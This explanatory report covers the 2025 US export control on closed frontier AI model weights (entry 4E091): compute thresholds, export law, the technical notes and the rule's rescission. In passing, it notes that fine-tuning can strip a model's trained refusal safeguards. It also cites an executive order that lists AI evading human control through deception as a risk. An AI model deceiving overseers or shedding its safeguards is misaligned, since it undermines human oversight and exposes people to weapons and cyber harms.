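# The 2025 US Export Control on Closed Frontier Model Weights and Its Rescission

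## What are model weights, and how do US export controls work?

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put the weights of the most advanced closed AI models on its export control list for the first time. The new entry, numbered 4E091, was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also tightened controls on AI chips. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls on civilian goods and on "dual-use" goods (those with both civilian and military uses), issued the rule as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would withdraw the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. BIS never enforced 4E091. The entry stayed in the regulations for 22 months, until a new rule removed it and most of the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November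 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

### Model weights

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. Developers design the structure of that series, called the model's architecture, but training sets most of the numbers in it, which are called weights. During training, the program processes large amounts of text or other data, and an algorithm measures how far the output is from the desired one and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. The output is meaningless before training, and nearly everything the model learns is stored in its weights. The rule uses the term "parameters" for the weights, which covers every value a model learns in training.

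A model's weights are stored as a file. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) that Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Meta used up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train the model. Someone who already has the file can run it on two servers with eight H100s each, or on one if they store the numbers less precisely. Almost all of the expense is in producing the file rather than copying it. In the 2025 rule, BIS wrote that architectures and supporting code are often public or can be reverse engineered, while producing new weights for an advanced model takes thousands of advanced chips and several months or more.

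Whoever holds the weights, the code and enough hardware can run the model without further contact with its developer. The developer cannot see their requests, refuse them or switch the model off. The holder can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training and can add new skills or remove existing behaviors, including the trained safeguards that make a model refuse, for instance, to help with a chemical weapon. BIS noted that access to the weights makes such safeguards easier to remove.

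Most people who use a closed-weight model (one whose weights the developer has not published) never have access to the weights. They type into an app, or their own software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The weights stay on servers run by the developer or a cloud company, and only text, images or other data pass between the user and the model. The developer can log this traffic, block a customer, add filters or withdraw the model. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through an API, but the altered weights stay on the provider's servers and are subject to its terms.

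### Training operations

BIS decided which models were advanced enough to control by the number of arithmetic steps used to train them, called training operations. The compute threshold at which 4E091 began to apply was 10^26 training operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. As BIS observed, developers set a "compute budget" before they start training, so a company generally knows in advance whether its model will reach the threshold.

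For language models there is a simple estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The 6 has two parts. When the model processes one token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations per parameter. The training algorithm then works backward through the network to find out how each parameter should change, and this takes about twice as much arithmetic, or another 4. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives

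6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

or a little over a third of the threshold. A model of the same size would have reached the line after about 41 trillion tokens.

The estimate is rough. It leaves out some of the arithmetic that relates tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the texts. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so the formula should count only those parameters, but developers of closed models seldom publish that number. The factor of 6 also does not fit every kind of training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own practice answers, which takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and learning from those answers takes more. Developers can count operations from their own records, but outside estimates for closed models have wide margins of error.

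### The export control system

The legal authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the act empowers the president to regulate exports of technologies and other items and directs that this be done mainly through the Commerce Department. BIS regulates these exports under a set of rules called the Export Administration Regulations.

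These regulations cover everything inside the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign-made goods, such as those in which controlled US content exceeds a set share of the value (25 percent for most destinations). Whether a covered item needs a license depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

The Commerce Control List classifies items by export control classification number, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* explains how to read these numbers. In 4E091, the 4 is the category, computers, which is one of ten that run from nuclear materials (0) to aerospace and propulsion (9). The E is the product group, technology, which means technical information. The other product groups are A for finished equipment and its parts, B for the machines that make or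 check such equipment, C for materials, and D for software.

The last three digits normally indicate the reason for control, with 000 to 099 reserved for national security. BIS instead controlled 4E091 for "regional stability", which it also used for advanced chips, and for anti-terrorism when the destination was Iran, Syria or North Korea. Goods with no entry on the list are labeled EAR99, and most of them can be exported without a license.

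Exporters usually classify their own items, but they can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to do it. BIS's *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation* still contained a special procedure for AI models on 17 May 2026, a year after the government disowned the rule. A developer could use that procedure to confirm that a model fell outside 4E091.

Once the exporter has a number, they usually check the Country Chart, a table with destinations down the side and reasons for control across the top. An X in a cell means that the exporter needs a license. BIS gives the example of a $10,000 item going to Chad under an invented entry, 2A000. The entry lists national security and anti-terrorism as reasons that apply to the item. Chad has an X in the relevant column for national security but not for anti-terrorism, and one X is enough to require a license. The exporter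 then looks for a license exception, a standing permission to ship a listed item without applying, provided that the shipment meets set conditions. The exception for low-value shipments has a $5,000 limit for this entry, so it does not apply. A second exception, for a group of approved countries, is available if the shipment meets its conditions. The chart mattered little for 4E091, because BIS required a license for every destination and set this out elsewhere in the regulations.

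An exporter who doesn't qualify for an exception applies for a license. BIS and other departments review the application under a policy they have announced in advance. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the license unless they find a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant shows good reason to grant it, and a policy of denial is stricter still. A license requirement can therefore mean anything from paperwork to a near ban, depending on the review policy and the exceptions.

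### What counts as an export

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an "export" includes any transmission out of the United States, in any manner. A company in California that copies a model's weights to a data center in Ireland is therefore exporting them. If the company later copies them from Ireland to Singapore, it makes a reexport, which is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. If a different company in Singapore then takes over the files, the change of user is an in-country transfer, even though nothing crosses a border. A control can apply to all of these acts, and 4E091 did.

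An export can also occur entirely within the United States. When someone releases technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country, BIS treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Visual inspection can count as a release if it reveals the technology, and so can a conversation. If an engineer on a temporary visa opens controlled files in a California office, that may therefore count as an export to the country named in their passport. Handing over a password or decryption key, knowing that it will give someone access to the files, requires the same authorization as handing over the files themselves.

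BIS listed model weights as technology, which the E in 4E091 denotes, so the deemed-export rule applied to them. That rule covers technology and source code, the human-readable form of a program, but not object code, the form that a machine executes. Weights are not instructions and are hardly readable by humans, so listing them as software would have invited a dispute over whether they more closely resemble source code or object code. BIS waived the resulting license requirement for many foreign employees.

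Sending or storing unclassified technology abroad also does not count as an export if end-to-end encryption protects the data to a set standard, no third party gets the means to decrypt it, and nobody intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo. This exemption is more useful for a backup copy than for a model in use, since an ordinary server has to decrypt the weights to run them.

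Using a model through an app or an API is treated differently from receiving its weights. BIS has long held that no export takes place when a company hosts software on a US server and lets people abroad use it, so long as they cannot download it and receive no code, license key or controlled technology, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, BIS also concluded that providing computing capacity over the cloud lay outside the regulations. The AI Diffusion Rule added no new restrictions on apps and APIs, so a person in a country that could not receive a model's weights might still be able to query the model. BIS did not narrow its position on remote access until November 2026, and then only for data centers that supply large amounts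 of computing power to companies based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau.

### Foreign-made items and published information

US export law also covers some goods that contain no American parts. Under a foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad falls under the regulations if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. A chip made in Taiwan can qualify because the factory's machines were built using US technology. BIS has written several of these rules, and each typically combines a test for the product with a test for the destination or recipient. An item that meets both tests is subject to US jurisdiction but does not necessarily need a license. The AI Diffusion Rule added a foreign direct product rule for model weights.

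US export regulations stop applying to technology and software once someone has made them available to the public without restrictions on passing them on, for example in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. BIS still controls a few kinds of published material, including certain encryption software and files that let a computer-controlled machine make a gun. Open-weight models fall under the general exclusion, and the AI Diffusion Rule did not control them.

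BIS used many of these tools to control the chips that train AI models before it used them on model weights. In October 2022 it began requiring a license to send China advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and certain chipmaking equipment. A year later it revised the performance limits and extended the chip controls to more countries, and to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, wherever they were buying (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

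## Why did the US government decide to control model weights?

Chip controls limit who can train an advanced model, but they do much less to stop someone from using a model that others have already trained, because running it takes far fewer chips. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024), a top American AI company could sell its most powerful system to China without applying for a license. In January 2025, the Commerce Department moved to close that gap by restricting where model weights could go. Fifteen months earlier, the government had only been asking companies who held their weights.

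### A reporting line at 10^26

The figure of 10^26 training operations was first used as a threshold for reporting to the government. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

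A company can't easily tell before training whether a model will fit that description, but it can count operations. Biden told the department to write technical conditions for reporting. Until it did, the conditions covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The threshold for data centers was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Running continuously at that speed, a data center would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

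Developers above the reporting threshold had to report their training plans, safety test results, who owned and possessed the model weights, and how they protected them. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information about industries that support national defense. The order only required disclosure, so a company that had filed its report could still send the weights abroad.

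BIS sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, companies would report any training run above 10^26 operations that they planned for the next six months, and they would have 30 days to answer BIS's questions. One stated purpose was to find out whether companies had adequate safeguards against theft by foreign adversaries. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds for models and data centers, and that the model threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". Four months later, BIS used the same model threshold for an export control, when few models, if any, exceeded it.

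### Weights as the thing to protect

RAND, a nonprofit research organization, had meanwhile studied how developers could keep weights from being stolen. For a May 2024 report, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and national security officials. The report focused on weights because they combine everything expensive about a model. It cited estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, a thief with the weights would need only the architecture, which might be possible to infer from the file, and enough computing power, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

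RAND also considered weights easier to guard than alternatives such as the architecture, which an engineer can memorize and many employees need to know. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and few people need to read the whole file. By RAND's count, one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly at least once, and arguably twice. RAND's work supports guarding weights closely, but RAND addressed its recommendations to the companies and left government action, such as export licensing, outside the scope of the study.

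In October 2024, *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) addressed the threat of theft, warning that foreign states "almost certainly aim to obtain and repurpose" the results of American AI work. It listed research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and cyber espionage as methods that competitors had used before. It classed weights as "critical technical artifacts", information that would make it much cheaper for an outsider to recreate or use a model. Its instructions on foreign intelligence threats were to review intelligence priorities, look for weak points in the AI supply chain, and consider access to such artifacts when screening foreign investments, and did not include an export control.

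### The doubt about legal authority

The Commerce Department had been considering an export control since at least May 2024, when a Reuters story carried by the Taipei Times (2024) described preliminary plans to restrict exports of closed models. That same week, two Republicans and two Democrats introduced the *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act* (2024), or ENFORCE Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would give BIS explicit power to restrict such exports.

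The House Foreign Affairs Committee explained that BIS could stop exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools but lacked "clear legal authority" over AI systems themselves. Part of the difficulty was the nature of weights, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race Against China*, an argument for the bill, describes as amounting to "a giant list of numbers". The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 predates the current generation of models and does not mention weights. But according to the law firm Fenwick's *Bipartisan Group Introduces Legislation to Control Exports of AI Systems*, BIS could already regulate emerging technologies under the 2018 act and had done so for some specific uses of AI. On that reading, the bill would expand and clarify BIS's existing power.

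The bill expressly named weights. It defined the systems it covered by what they could do, listing nearly the same three dangers as Executive Order 14110, and set no compute threshold. It gave the Commerce Department a year to write a final definition. Beyond exports, it would have let the president require Americans to get a license for work that supported such systems anywhere in the world. The committee gave the example of an American researcher in a Chinese lab. The committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May 2024, but Congress did not enact it before its term ended in early January 2025.

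The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule under the 2018 act, citing its general power to regulate exports of items under US jurisdiction and its power to keep a control list and require licenses. When citing these powers, BIS did not discuss whether a file of learned numbers is such an item. It listed weights as technology, which export law already covered. A company challenging the rule could have used the ENFORCE Act as a sign that members of Congress saw a gap in the law, although courts seldom read much into failed bills. BIS never enforced the control on weights, 4E091, so no company had to challenge it.

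### The argument in the rule

BIS wrote that it had spent the past year studying further controls with the departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence agencies. It named four harms that advanced models could make easier: new military and intelligence applications, the development of weapons of mass destruction by non-experts, powerful cyberattacks, and human rights abuses such as mass surveillance. It cited the Director of National Intelligence's annual threat assessment of February 2024 for these harms, and also a Department of Homeland Security report from April 2024 for weapons of mass destruction. BIS gave the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data that supplies protocols and troubleshooting advice to a non-expert.

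As BIS presented them, both documents assess what AI might enable, but neither explains why the danger should begin at 10^26 operations. BIS said that existing models had shown "concerning capabilities" and that government experts agreed models at the threshold would significantly lower the barriers to dangerous activities, but it attached no test results. The threshold depended as much on what BIS could still control as on what it considered dangerous. BIS's other reason, which is easier to check, was that controlling smaller models would achieve nothing, because companies already stored their weights all over the world and foreign developers offered comparable models.

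BIS reasoned that a rival with a model's architecture and code would still need the weights, which it could get by training its own or acquiring someone else's. Training at this scale takes thousands of advanced chips, which the chip controls were supposed to deny to countries of concern (Macau and the states under a US arms embargo, including China). But a rival could still acquire a finished model if BIS controlled only chips, or train its own if BIS controlled only weights and the rival had enough chips. BIS therefore adopted both controls in one rule.

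Weights are also harder to contain than chips. A chip smuggler must move physical goods, and each shipment adds a limited amount of computing power, whereas someone who steals weights can copy them and send them anywhere immediately. BIS doubted that anyone could then stop the copies from spreading. It wrote that a terrorist organization with the weights could gain permanent access to everything the model can do, and that the trained safeguards would be little help.

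BIS restricted possession of the weights but not use of the model through an app or API, because it wanted people abroad to benefit from advanced models while the files stayed in secure places. It also expected that delaying the spread of each generation's weights would give developers and officials time to learn what the models could do and to develop safeguards.

### From one diversion to a worldwide license

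BIS required a license for every destination, allies included. Its main reason was that the potential risks from "even one case of diversion" were extreme, where diversion means that an item ends up with someone who should not have it. Some simple arithmetic helps to show how far that reason goes. If n sites hold copies of the weights, and each has an independent probability p of leaking them in a given year, then

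probability of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose each site holding the weights has a 1 percent chance of a leak each year. With twenty sites, the yearly risk is about 18 percent. These numbers are invented, but the pattern supports BIS's position. One leak is enough to lose control of the model, so every additional copy adds to the risk, even in a friendly country with good security. Exempting some countries would also have created a route around the control. BIS cited press reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries, and it expected the risk to be greater with weights.

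The same arithmetic also shows the limits of the argument. If ten of the twenty sites are in the United States, stopping every export still leaves an almost 10 percent chance of a leak each year. An export license requirement does not cover weights that stay on a developer's American servers, and thieves would ignore it. We can't infer from the size of the possible loss how much a license requirement would reduce the chance of a leak.

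A worldwide license requirement let BIS attach security conditions to exemptions, which was a better justification for it than the extreme risk BIS cited. BIS created a license exception for companies headquartered in the United States or in 18 partner countries that it considered low-risk. These companies could hold controlled weights almost anywhere outside the countries of concern if they protected them in specified ways. But the security conditions were the last part of the control due to take effect, on 15 January 2026, eight months after the license requirement itself.

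The exception also shows that BIS weighed the risk of diversion against the benefits of allowing exports, even though the possible loss from a single diversion was very large. BIS acknowledged some risk even with a vetted recipient in an allied country, but accepted it because American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well, and because foreign companies might find uses that American ones would miss.

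On those terms there was a good case for acting in January 2025, because the government could later relax a control that proved too strict but could not recall leaked weights. The control would also have imposed little burden at first. Few companies were near the threshold, customers abroad could keep using APIs, and BIS expected the whole rule, including its chip controls, to generate only about 800 additional filings.

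The most serious objection is that a license requirement would seldom have stopped a sale to China. BIS itself observed that developers held their most advanced weights closely, and they had commercial reasons not to give them to a competitor. The requirement would mostly have affected transfers to the developers' own servers and trusted partners abroad. The remaining risk was theft, which called for better security at the developers, the subject of RAND's report.

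The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) opposed the ENFORCE Act, one of the 2024 proposals, arguing that AI changes too quickly for traditional licensing and that controls would help foreign competitors. It preferred reviews by the government's AI Safety Institute under Executive Order 14110. Some experts cited in Verdict's *Will US export curbs on proprietary AI models be effective* doubted that restricting closed models would accomplish much while more companies were publishing open ones. BIS replied that the best open-weight models were still less powerful than the best closed ones.

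BIS argued convincingly for keeping weights out of poorly secured places. Its argument for licensing transfers between well-secured places was weaker because it depended on security conditions that were still a year away.

### An interim final rule

A US agency normally publishes a proposed rule, takes comments, and then issues a final version. BIS followed this process for its reporting proposal in September 2024. It issued the AI Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the agency takes comments. It could do this because the Export Control Reform Act exempts export control rules from the usual requirements for notice, public comment and a delay before taking effect.

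BIS issued the rule without first proposing it, but gave companies 120 days from publication before they had to comply. Agencies often skip the notice for export controls so that companies cannot rush goods out before a restriction begins, a reason that fits this rule poorly given the delay. BIS said companies could use the time to study the rule and comment on it, which they could also have done with a proposal. Its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gives one practical reason for immediate effect, which is that companies able to move quickly could start using the new license exceptions and authorizations at once.

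The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump succeeded Biden. BIS did not explain the date in its account of the policy review or of the rulemaking procedure. The most likely explanation is that a proposed rule would have left the decision to the next administration. The reporting system shows the risk to unfinished work, since BIS had not issued a final version when Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January (the date given in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). An interim final rule would stay in the regulations until the new administration acted to remove it. But the 120 days ran until 15 May, so Trump's officials would decide whether anyone had to comply.

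## Which models did the classification cover?

The heading of entry 4E091 covers the parameters of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. Three technical notes define the terms in the heading, and two other notes exclude some models that would otherwise qualify. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also described the control in the preamble, the long explanation printed before the regulatory text, but that description differs from the regulatory text on both exclusions. Only the regulatory text amends the regulations and binds exporters, although lawyers and courts often turn to a preamble when the text is unclear.

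BIS used one threshold for every kind of model. It did not copy the lower threshold of 10^23 operations that Executive Order 14110 had set for biological models, even though its own example of a dangerous model was trained on chemical or biological data. A biology model trained with 10^24 operations therefore met the order's conditions for reporting, but 4E091 did not control its weights. 4E091 did cover a video generator trained with 10^26 operations, even if it had no obvious military use.

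BIS counted operations as a "reasonable proxy" for performance. It cited research showing that performance depends largely on the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the amount of computation. Researchers disagreed about whether extra computation should go into more parameters or more data, but BIS saw a general consensus that more computation goes with better performance for a fixed architecture. The restriction to a fixed architecture weakens the argument, because 4E091 applied the same measure to models with different architectures and training methods. BIS also wrote that developers of closed models had private techniques that produced more capable models with the same computation. It promised to consider better measures as they became available.

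### Parameters and operations

A parameter is "any value learned during training", so the term includes biases, which are constants that a network adds to its sums. The definition excludes values that developers choose, such as the number of layers, as well as the model's code, architecture and training data. 4E091 therefore did not stop a company from exporting the program that runs a controlled model, as long as the company did not export the weights too. BIS set no minimum number of parameters, and the notes leave unclear whether one layer of a controlled model would need a license on its own.

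Operations are the arithmetic steps in pre-training (the long first stage, usually on general data) and in any later training, including fine-tuning. The count excludes collecting and curating the training data, and running the finished model for users. BIS told developers to count every step of the forward and backward passes "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations", which seems to mean that they should calculate the total from the model's design, not from how heavily the chips were used. The notes make no adjustment for numerical precision, so multiplying two 8-bit numbers counts as much as multiplying two 32-bit numbers.

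The worked example in the notes, a single-layer network, gives 6 operations per weight per data point, the same as the usual estimate for language models.

Operations used in further training are added to a model's existing count. Suppose a developer trains a closed model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold, and then fine-tunes it with another 6 × 10^24. The fine-tuned version has a total of 1.01 × 10^26 and falls under 4E091, while the original does not.

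### Training on another model's output

The exclusion for data collection would have left an easy way around the threshold. A developer can train a model on the output of another, a method called distillation, and the new model can pick up much of the original's ability with far fewer operations. The third technical note addresses this problem, though BIS did not discuss it in the preamble.

The note applies when more than 10 percent of a model's training operations use unpublished data that a single other model generated. The developer must then add the operations used to generate the data. If the generating model's weights are also unpublished, the developer must add the operations used to train it.

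These additions can be much larger than the original count. Imagine a company that trains a new model with 2 × 10^25 operations, 30 percent of them on unpublished text from its own closed model. That older model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, and generating the text took 10^24. The new model's official total is

(2 × 10^25) + (0.1 × 10^25) + (9 × 10^25) = 1.11 × 10^26

so it falls under 4E091, although four-fifths of the operations went into a model that was itself below the threshold. If the generated text had accounted for 9 percent of the training operations, the total would have been 2 × 10^25. If the older model had been open-weight, it would have been 2.1 × 10^25.

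When several closed models supplied the data, the developer added the training operations of only the largest. The note is unclear about whether each model had to pass 10 percent on its own. Its opening sentence refers to a single model, which would let a developer stay below the limit by taking 9 percent from each of several models. A later sentence refers to multiple models that together supply more than 10 percent, and BIS could have relied on it to prevent this. Developers did not have to count any training operation twice, such as when two generating models had both learned from the same older one.

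The notes seem to cover reinforcement learning, though they do not mention it. BIS treated checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) and fine-tuned variants as the same generating model. If more than 10 percent of the training operations went to training a model on its own answers, the developer would apparently also have had to count the operations used to produce those answers.

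### Technology or software?

BIS gave no reason for listing weights as technology, though the preamble describes AI models as "software programs". The export regulations define software as a collection of programs and a program as a sequence of instructions, and a file of weights contains no instructions. The regulations define technology as information necessary for activities such as developing, producing or using an item.

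Weights do not fit that definition well either. Technology in this sense usually means knowledge about a product, such as a blueprint or a manual, whereas weights are part of the product. BIS avoided the problem by naming parameters in the heading, so that an exporter did not have to show that the parameters were necessary for anything else. The technology label still brought weights under the deemed-export rule.

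### Models made abroad

A foreign developer's model could also fall under 4E091. The rule's foreign direct product provision applied US export law to weights at or above the threshold if they were produced using certain listed chips or computers under US jurisdiction. BIS adapted the provision from wording it had written for factories, which refers to a "major component" of a plant. Here, the plant is a data center, its major components are chips and servers, and its product is a file of weights. A French company that trained a closed model with 10^26 operations on Nvidia's advanced chips in France would have had to follow US rules before sending the weights to another country.

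BIS specified that foreign-made weights remained covered after fine-tuning or quantization (storing the numbers less precisely to save memory), even if the later work used chips outside the listed categories. BIS did not add the same clarification for weights made in the United States, but the result was presumably the same, because a quantized copy still consists of values that the model learned in training.

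### Models built on published weights

Note 1 excludes published weights, and therefore all open-weight models. It also excludes closed models derived from published weights, if the additional training stays within a limit. BIS wanted users to be able to fine-tune open-weight models without making the resulting models subject to the control.

In the regulatory text, the limit is 2.5 × 10^25 additional operations or 25 percent of "the training 'operations' defined in Note 2", whichever is higher. The preamble gives the fixed amount as 2 × 10^25. If M stands for the number of operations in Note 2, the binding version is

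limit on additional training = the larger of 2.5 × 10^25 and 0.25 × M

The two amounts are equal when M is 10^26. The fixed amount applies when M is smaller, and the percentage applies when it is larger. If M is 4 × 10^25, a quarter of it is 10^25, so the developer may use the fixed 2.5 × 10^25. If M is 4 × 10^26, the limit rises to 10^26. With the preamble's figure, the amounts would be equal at 8 × 10^25. The binding figure is exactly a quarter of the compute threshold, which suggests that BIS chose it deliberately and that the preamble's figure was rounded or left over from a draft.

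The meaning of M is less clear because the entry contains two notes numbered 2. One is the technical note that defines operations. The other is the exclusion for closed models no better than the best open one, which refers to the number of operations needed to match that open model. Law firms read the reference to note 2 differently. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes the limit as 25 percent of "total training" operations, while ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes it as 25 percent of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model.

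ArentFox Schiff's reading is closer to the preamble, where "Note 2" refers to the exclusion for closed models. Even so, a later developer might match the best open model with fewer operations than were used to train it. BIS was clearer in another part of the rule, which let certain approved data centers fine-tune a controlled model by up to 25 percent of "the training operations of the original AI model", according to the copy in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). BIS could have used the same words in Note 1 if it had meant the original model's training operations.

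None of this made a difference in January 2025, because open-weight models were still too small. A derived model needed a license only if its total training, including that of the published model, reached 10^26 operations. Note 1 allowed at most 2.5 × 10^25 operations of additional training, so the exclusion could only help someone who started from a published model of at least 7.5 × 10^25. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models of the time, took about 3.8 × 10^25. A developer would have had to add 6.2 × 10^25 operations to reach the threshold, well over twice what Note 1 allowed.

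### Closed models no better than the best open one

The preamble exempts closed models that are "less powerful" than the most powerful open-weight model. BIS reasoned that nobody would have an incentive to divert the weights of a weaker closed model when anyone could download the most powerful open-weight one.

Note 2 sets a test based on training operations, whereas the preamble compares what two models can do. It exempts a closed model if the developer trained it with fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one. The calculation assumes "the most efficient 'published' methods" and measures capability by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", which are standard tests for comparing models.

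The exclusion in Note 2 has no effect unless matching the best open model takes more than 10^26 operations. If it takes 3 × 10^25, Note 2 exempts only closed models below that number, which the heading does not cover anyway. If it takes 3 × 10^26, Note 2 exempts every closed model below that number, and the effective threshold triples.

Consider a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations:

| Operations needed to match the best open model | Closed model compared with the best open model | Status under the preamble's test | Status under Note 2 |
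|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 | Weaker | Exempt | Controlled |
| 3 × 10^25 | Stronger | Controlled | Controlled |
| 3 × 10^26 | Weaker | Exempt | Exempt |
| 3 × 10^26 | Stronger | Controlled | Exempt |

The tests would always agree if every developer got the same capability from the same number of operations. In the table's top row, the developer uses its operations inefficiently and produces a model not worth stealing, but Note 2 still leaves the model under control. In the bottom row, Note 2 exempts a model that is more capable than anything open to the public, because its developer has better methods than anyone has published. The second failure is more serious because BIS believed that the leading closed developers had this kind of advantage.

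The law firms split on this exclusion as well. Thompson Hine followed the preamble and told clients that closed models less powerful than the best open one were exempt from the control, even if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations. Perkins Coie and ArentFox Schiff described the test in Note 2. Their reading is safer because Note 2 is the binding text. The preamble's test fits the purpose better, but a developer can't apply it until the model exists and someone has evaluated it. A count of operations is available earlier, so it is more useful to a company deciding where to build and store a model.

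As Note 2 was worded, the exclusion almost certainly excluded no models when the rule came out. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and anyone who could repeat the best open-weight model's training could match it with no more operations than its developer had used. Others might have needed more only if the developer had published the weights but kept an unusually efficient training method secret.

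BIS expected the number only to rise as open models improved. It wrote that the number "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", so that companies could rely on the exclusion. Suppose the number is 3 × 10^26, and researchers then publish a method that would produce an equally capable model with half as many operations. If the number fell to 1.5 × 10^26, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would lose the exclusion. Under BIS's rule, the model keeps it. ArentFox Schiff described a scale that floats upward with open releases.

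This protection works only if someone calculates the number before the new method appears. A company that first did the calculation afterward, using the most efficient published methods as Note 2 requires, would arrive at 1.5 × 10^26. Note 2 does not set a date for the calculation or require anyone to record the result. It also doesn't list the benchmarks or explain how to combine them, so two companies could choose different sets, disagree about which open model was the most advanced, and end up with different thresholds.

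### How a developer classified its model

A developer could apply most of the entry using its own records. It knew whether it had published the weights, whether it had started from someone else's published model, how many operations it had used and how much of its data came from other models. Only a company at or above 10^26 operations needed to consider the exclusions.

To use Note 2, the company also needed information about other developers' models, and BIS offered two options. The company could classify the model itself, using either guidance published by BIS or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. It could also send BIS a classification request. The institute was a Commerce Department body that evaluated advanced models, and the Energy Department runs the national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons.

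BIS described the role of the institute and the Energy Department inconsistently. In the preamble, they determine which closed models are less powerful than the best open one, which suggests an official finding. Under Note 2, a company may rely on their opinions "should such opinions have been published". BIS did not require them to issue an opinion and set no deadline for one.

Without guidance or an opinion, a company had little basis for classifying its own model under Note 2. It would have had to choose the benchmarks, identify the best open model and estimate how cheaply someone could match it, and it would have borne the risk if BIS later disagreed. ArentFox Schiff acknowledged that comparing a closed model with an open one might be difficult and pointed its clients to the classification request. Since the answer depended on which open models existed at the time, even a company that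 got a clear ruling that its model was controlled might have had reason to ask again after the next major open release.

### Models above the threshold

When BIS issued the rule, it described models trained with 10^26 operations as the next generation. A few months earlier, it had said that all or virtually all models in use fell below that threshold. Perkins Coie also concluded, in an article dated 6 March 2025, that the control would not affect any existing model. It estimated that the threshold was roughly double the number of operations used to train the most advanced models at the time, which implies about 5 × 10^25 operations for the largest of them. The firm did not show a calculation, and developers of leading closed models seldom published their operation counts.

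By then, the estimate was probably out of date. On 17 February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released a closed-weight model called Grok 3 and said that it had used ten times the compute of earlier leading models. Ten times Perkins Coie's implied figure would be 5 × 10^26. That was a marketing claim, but the size of xAI's data center in Memphis makes a total above the threshold likely. The company had installed about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips there in 2024 and was adding more. Each can perform about 10^15 operations per second at a precision common in training. If the chips achieved 40 percent of that speed, a typical rate for a large training run, the time needed to reach the threshold would be

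10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds

or about 29 days. Training runs for leading models usually last longer than that.

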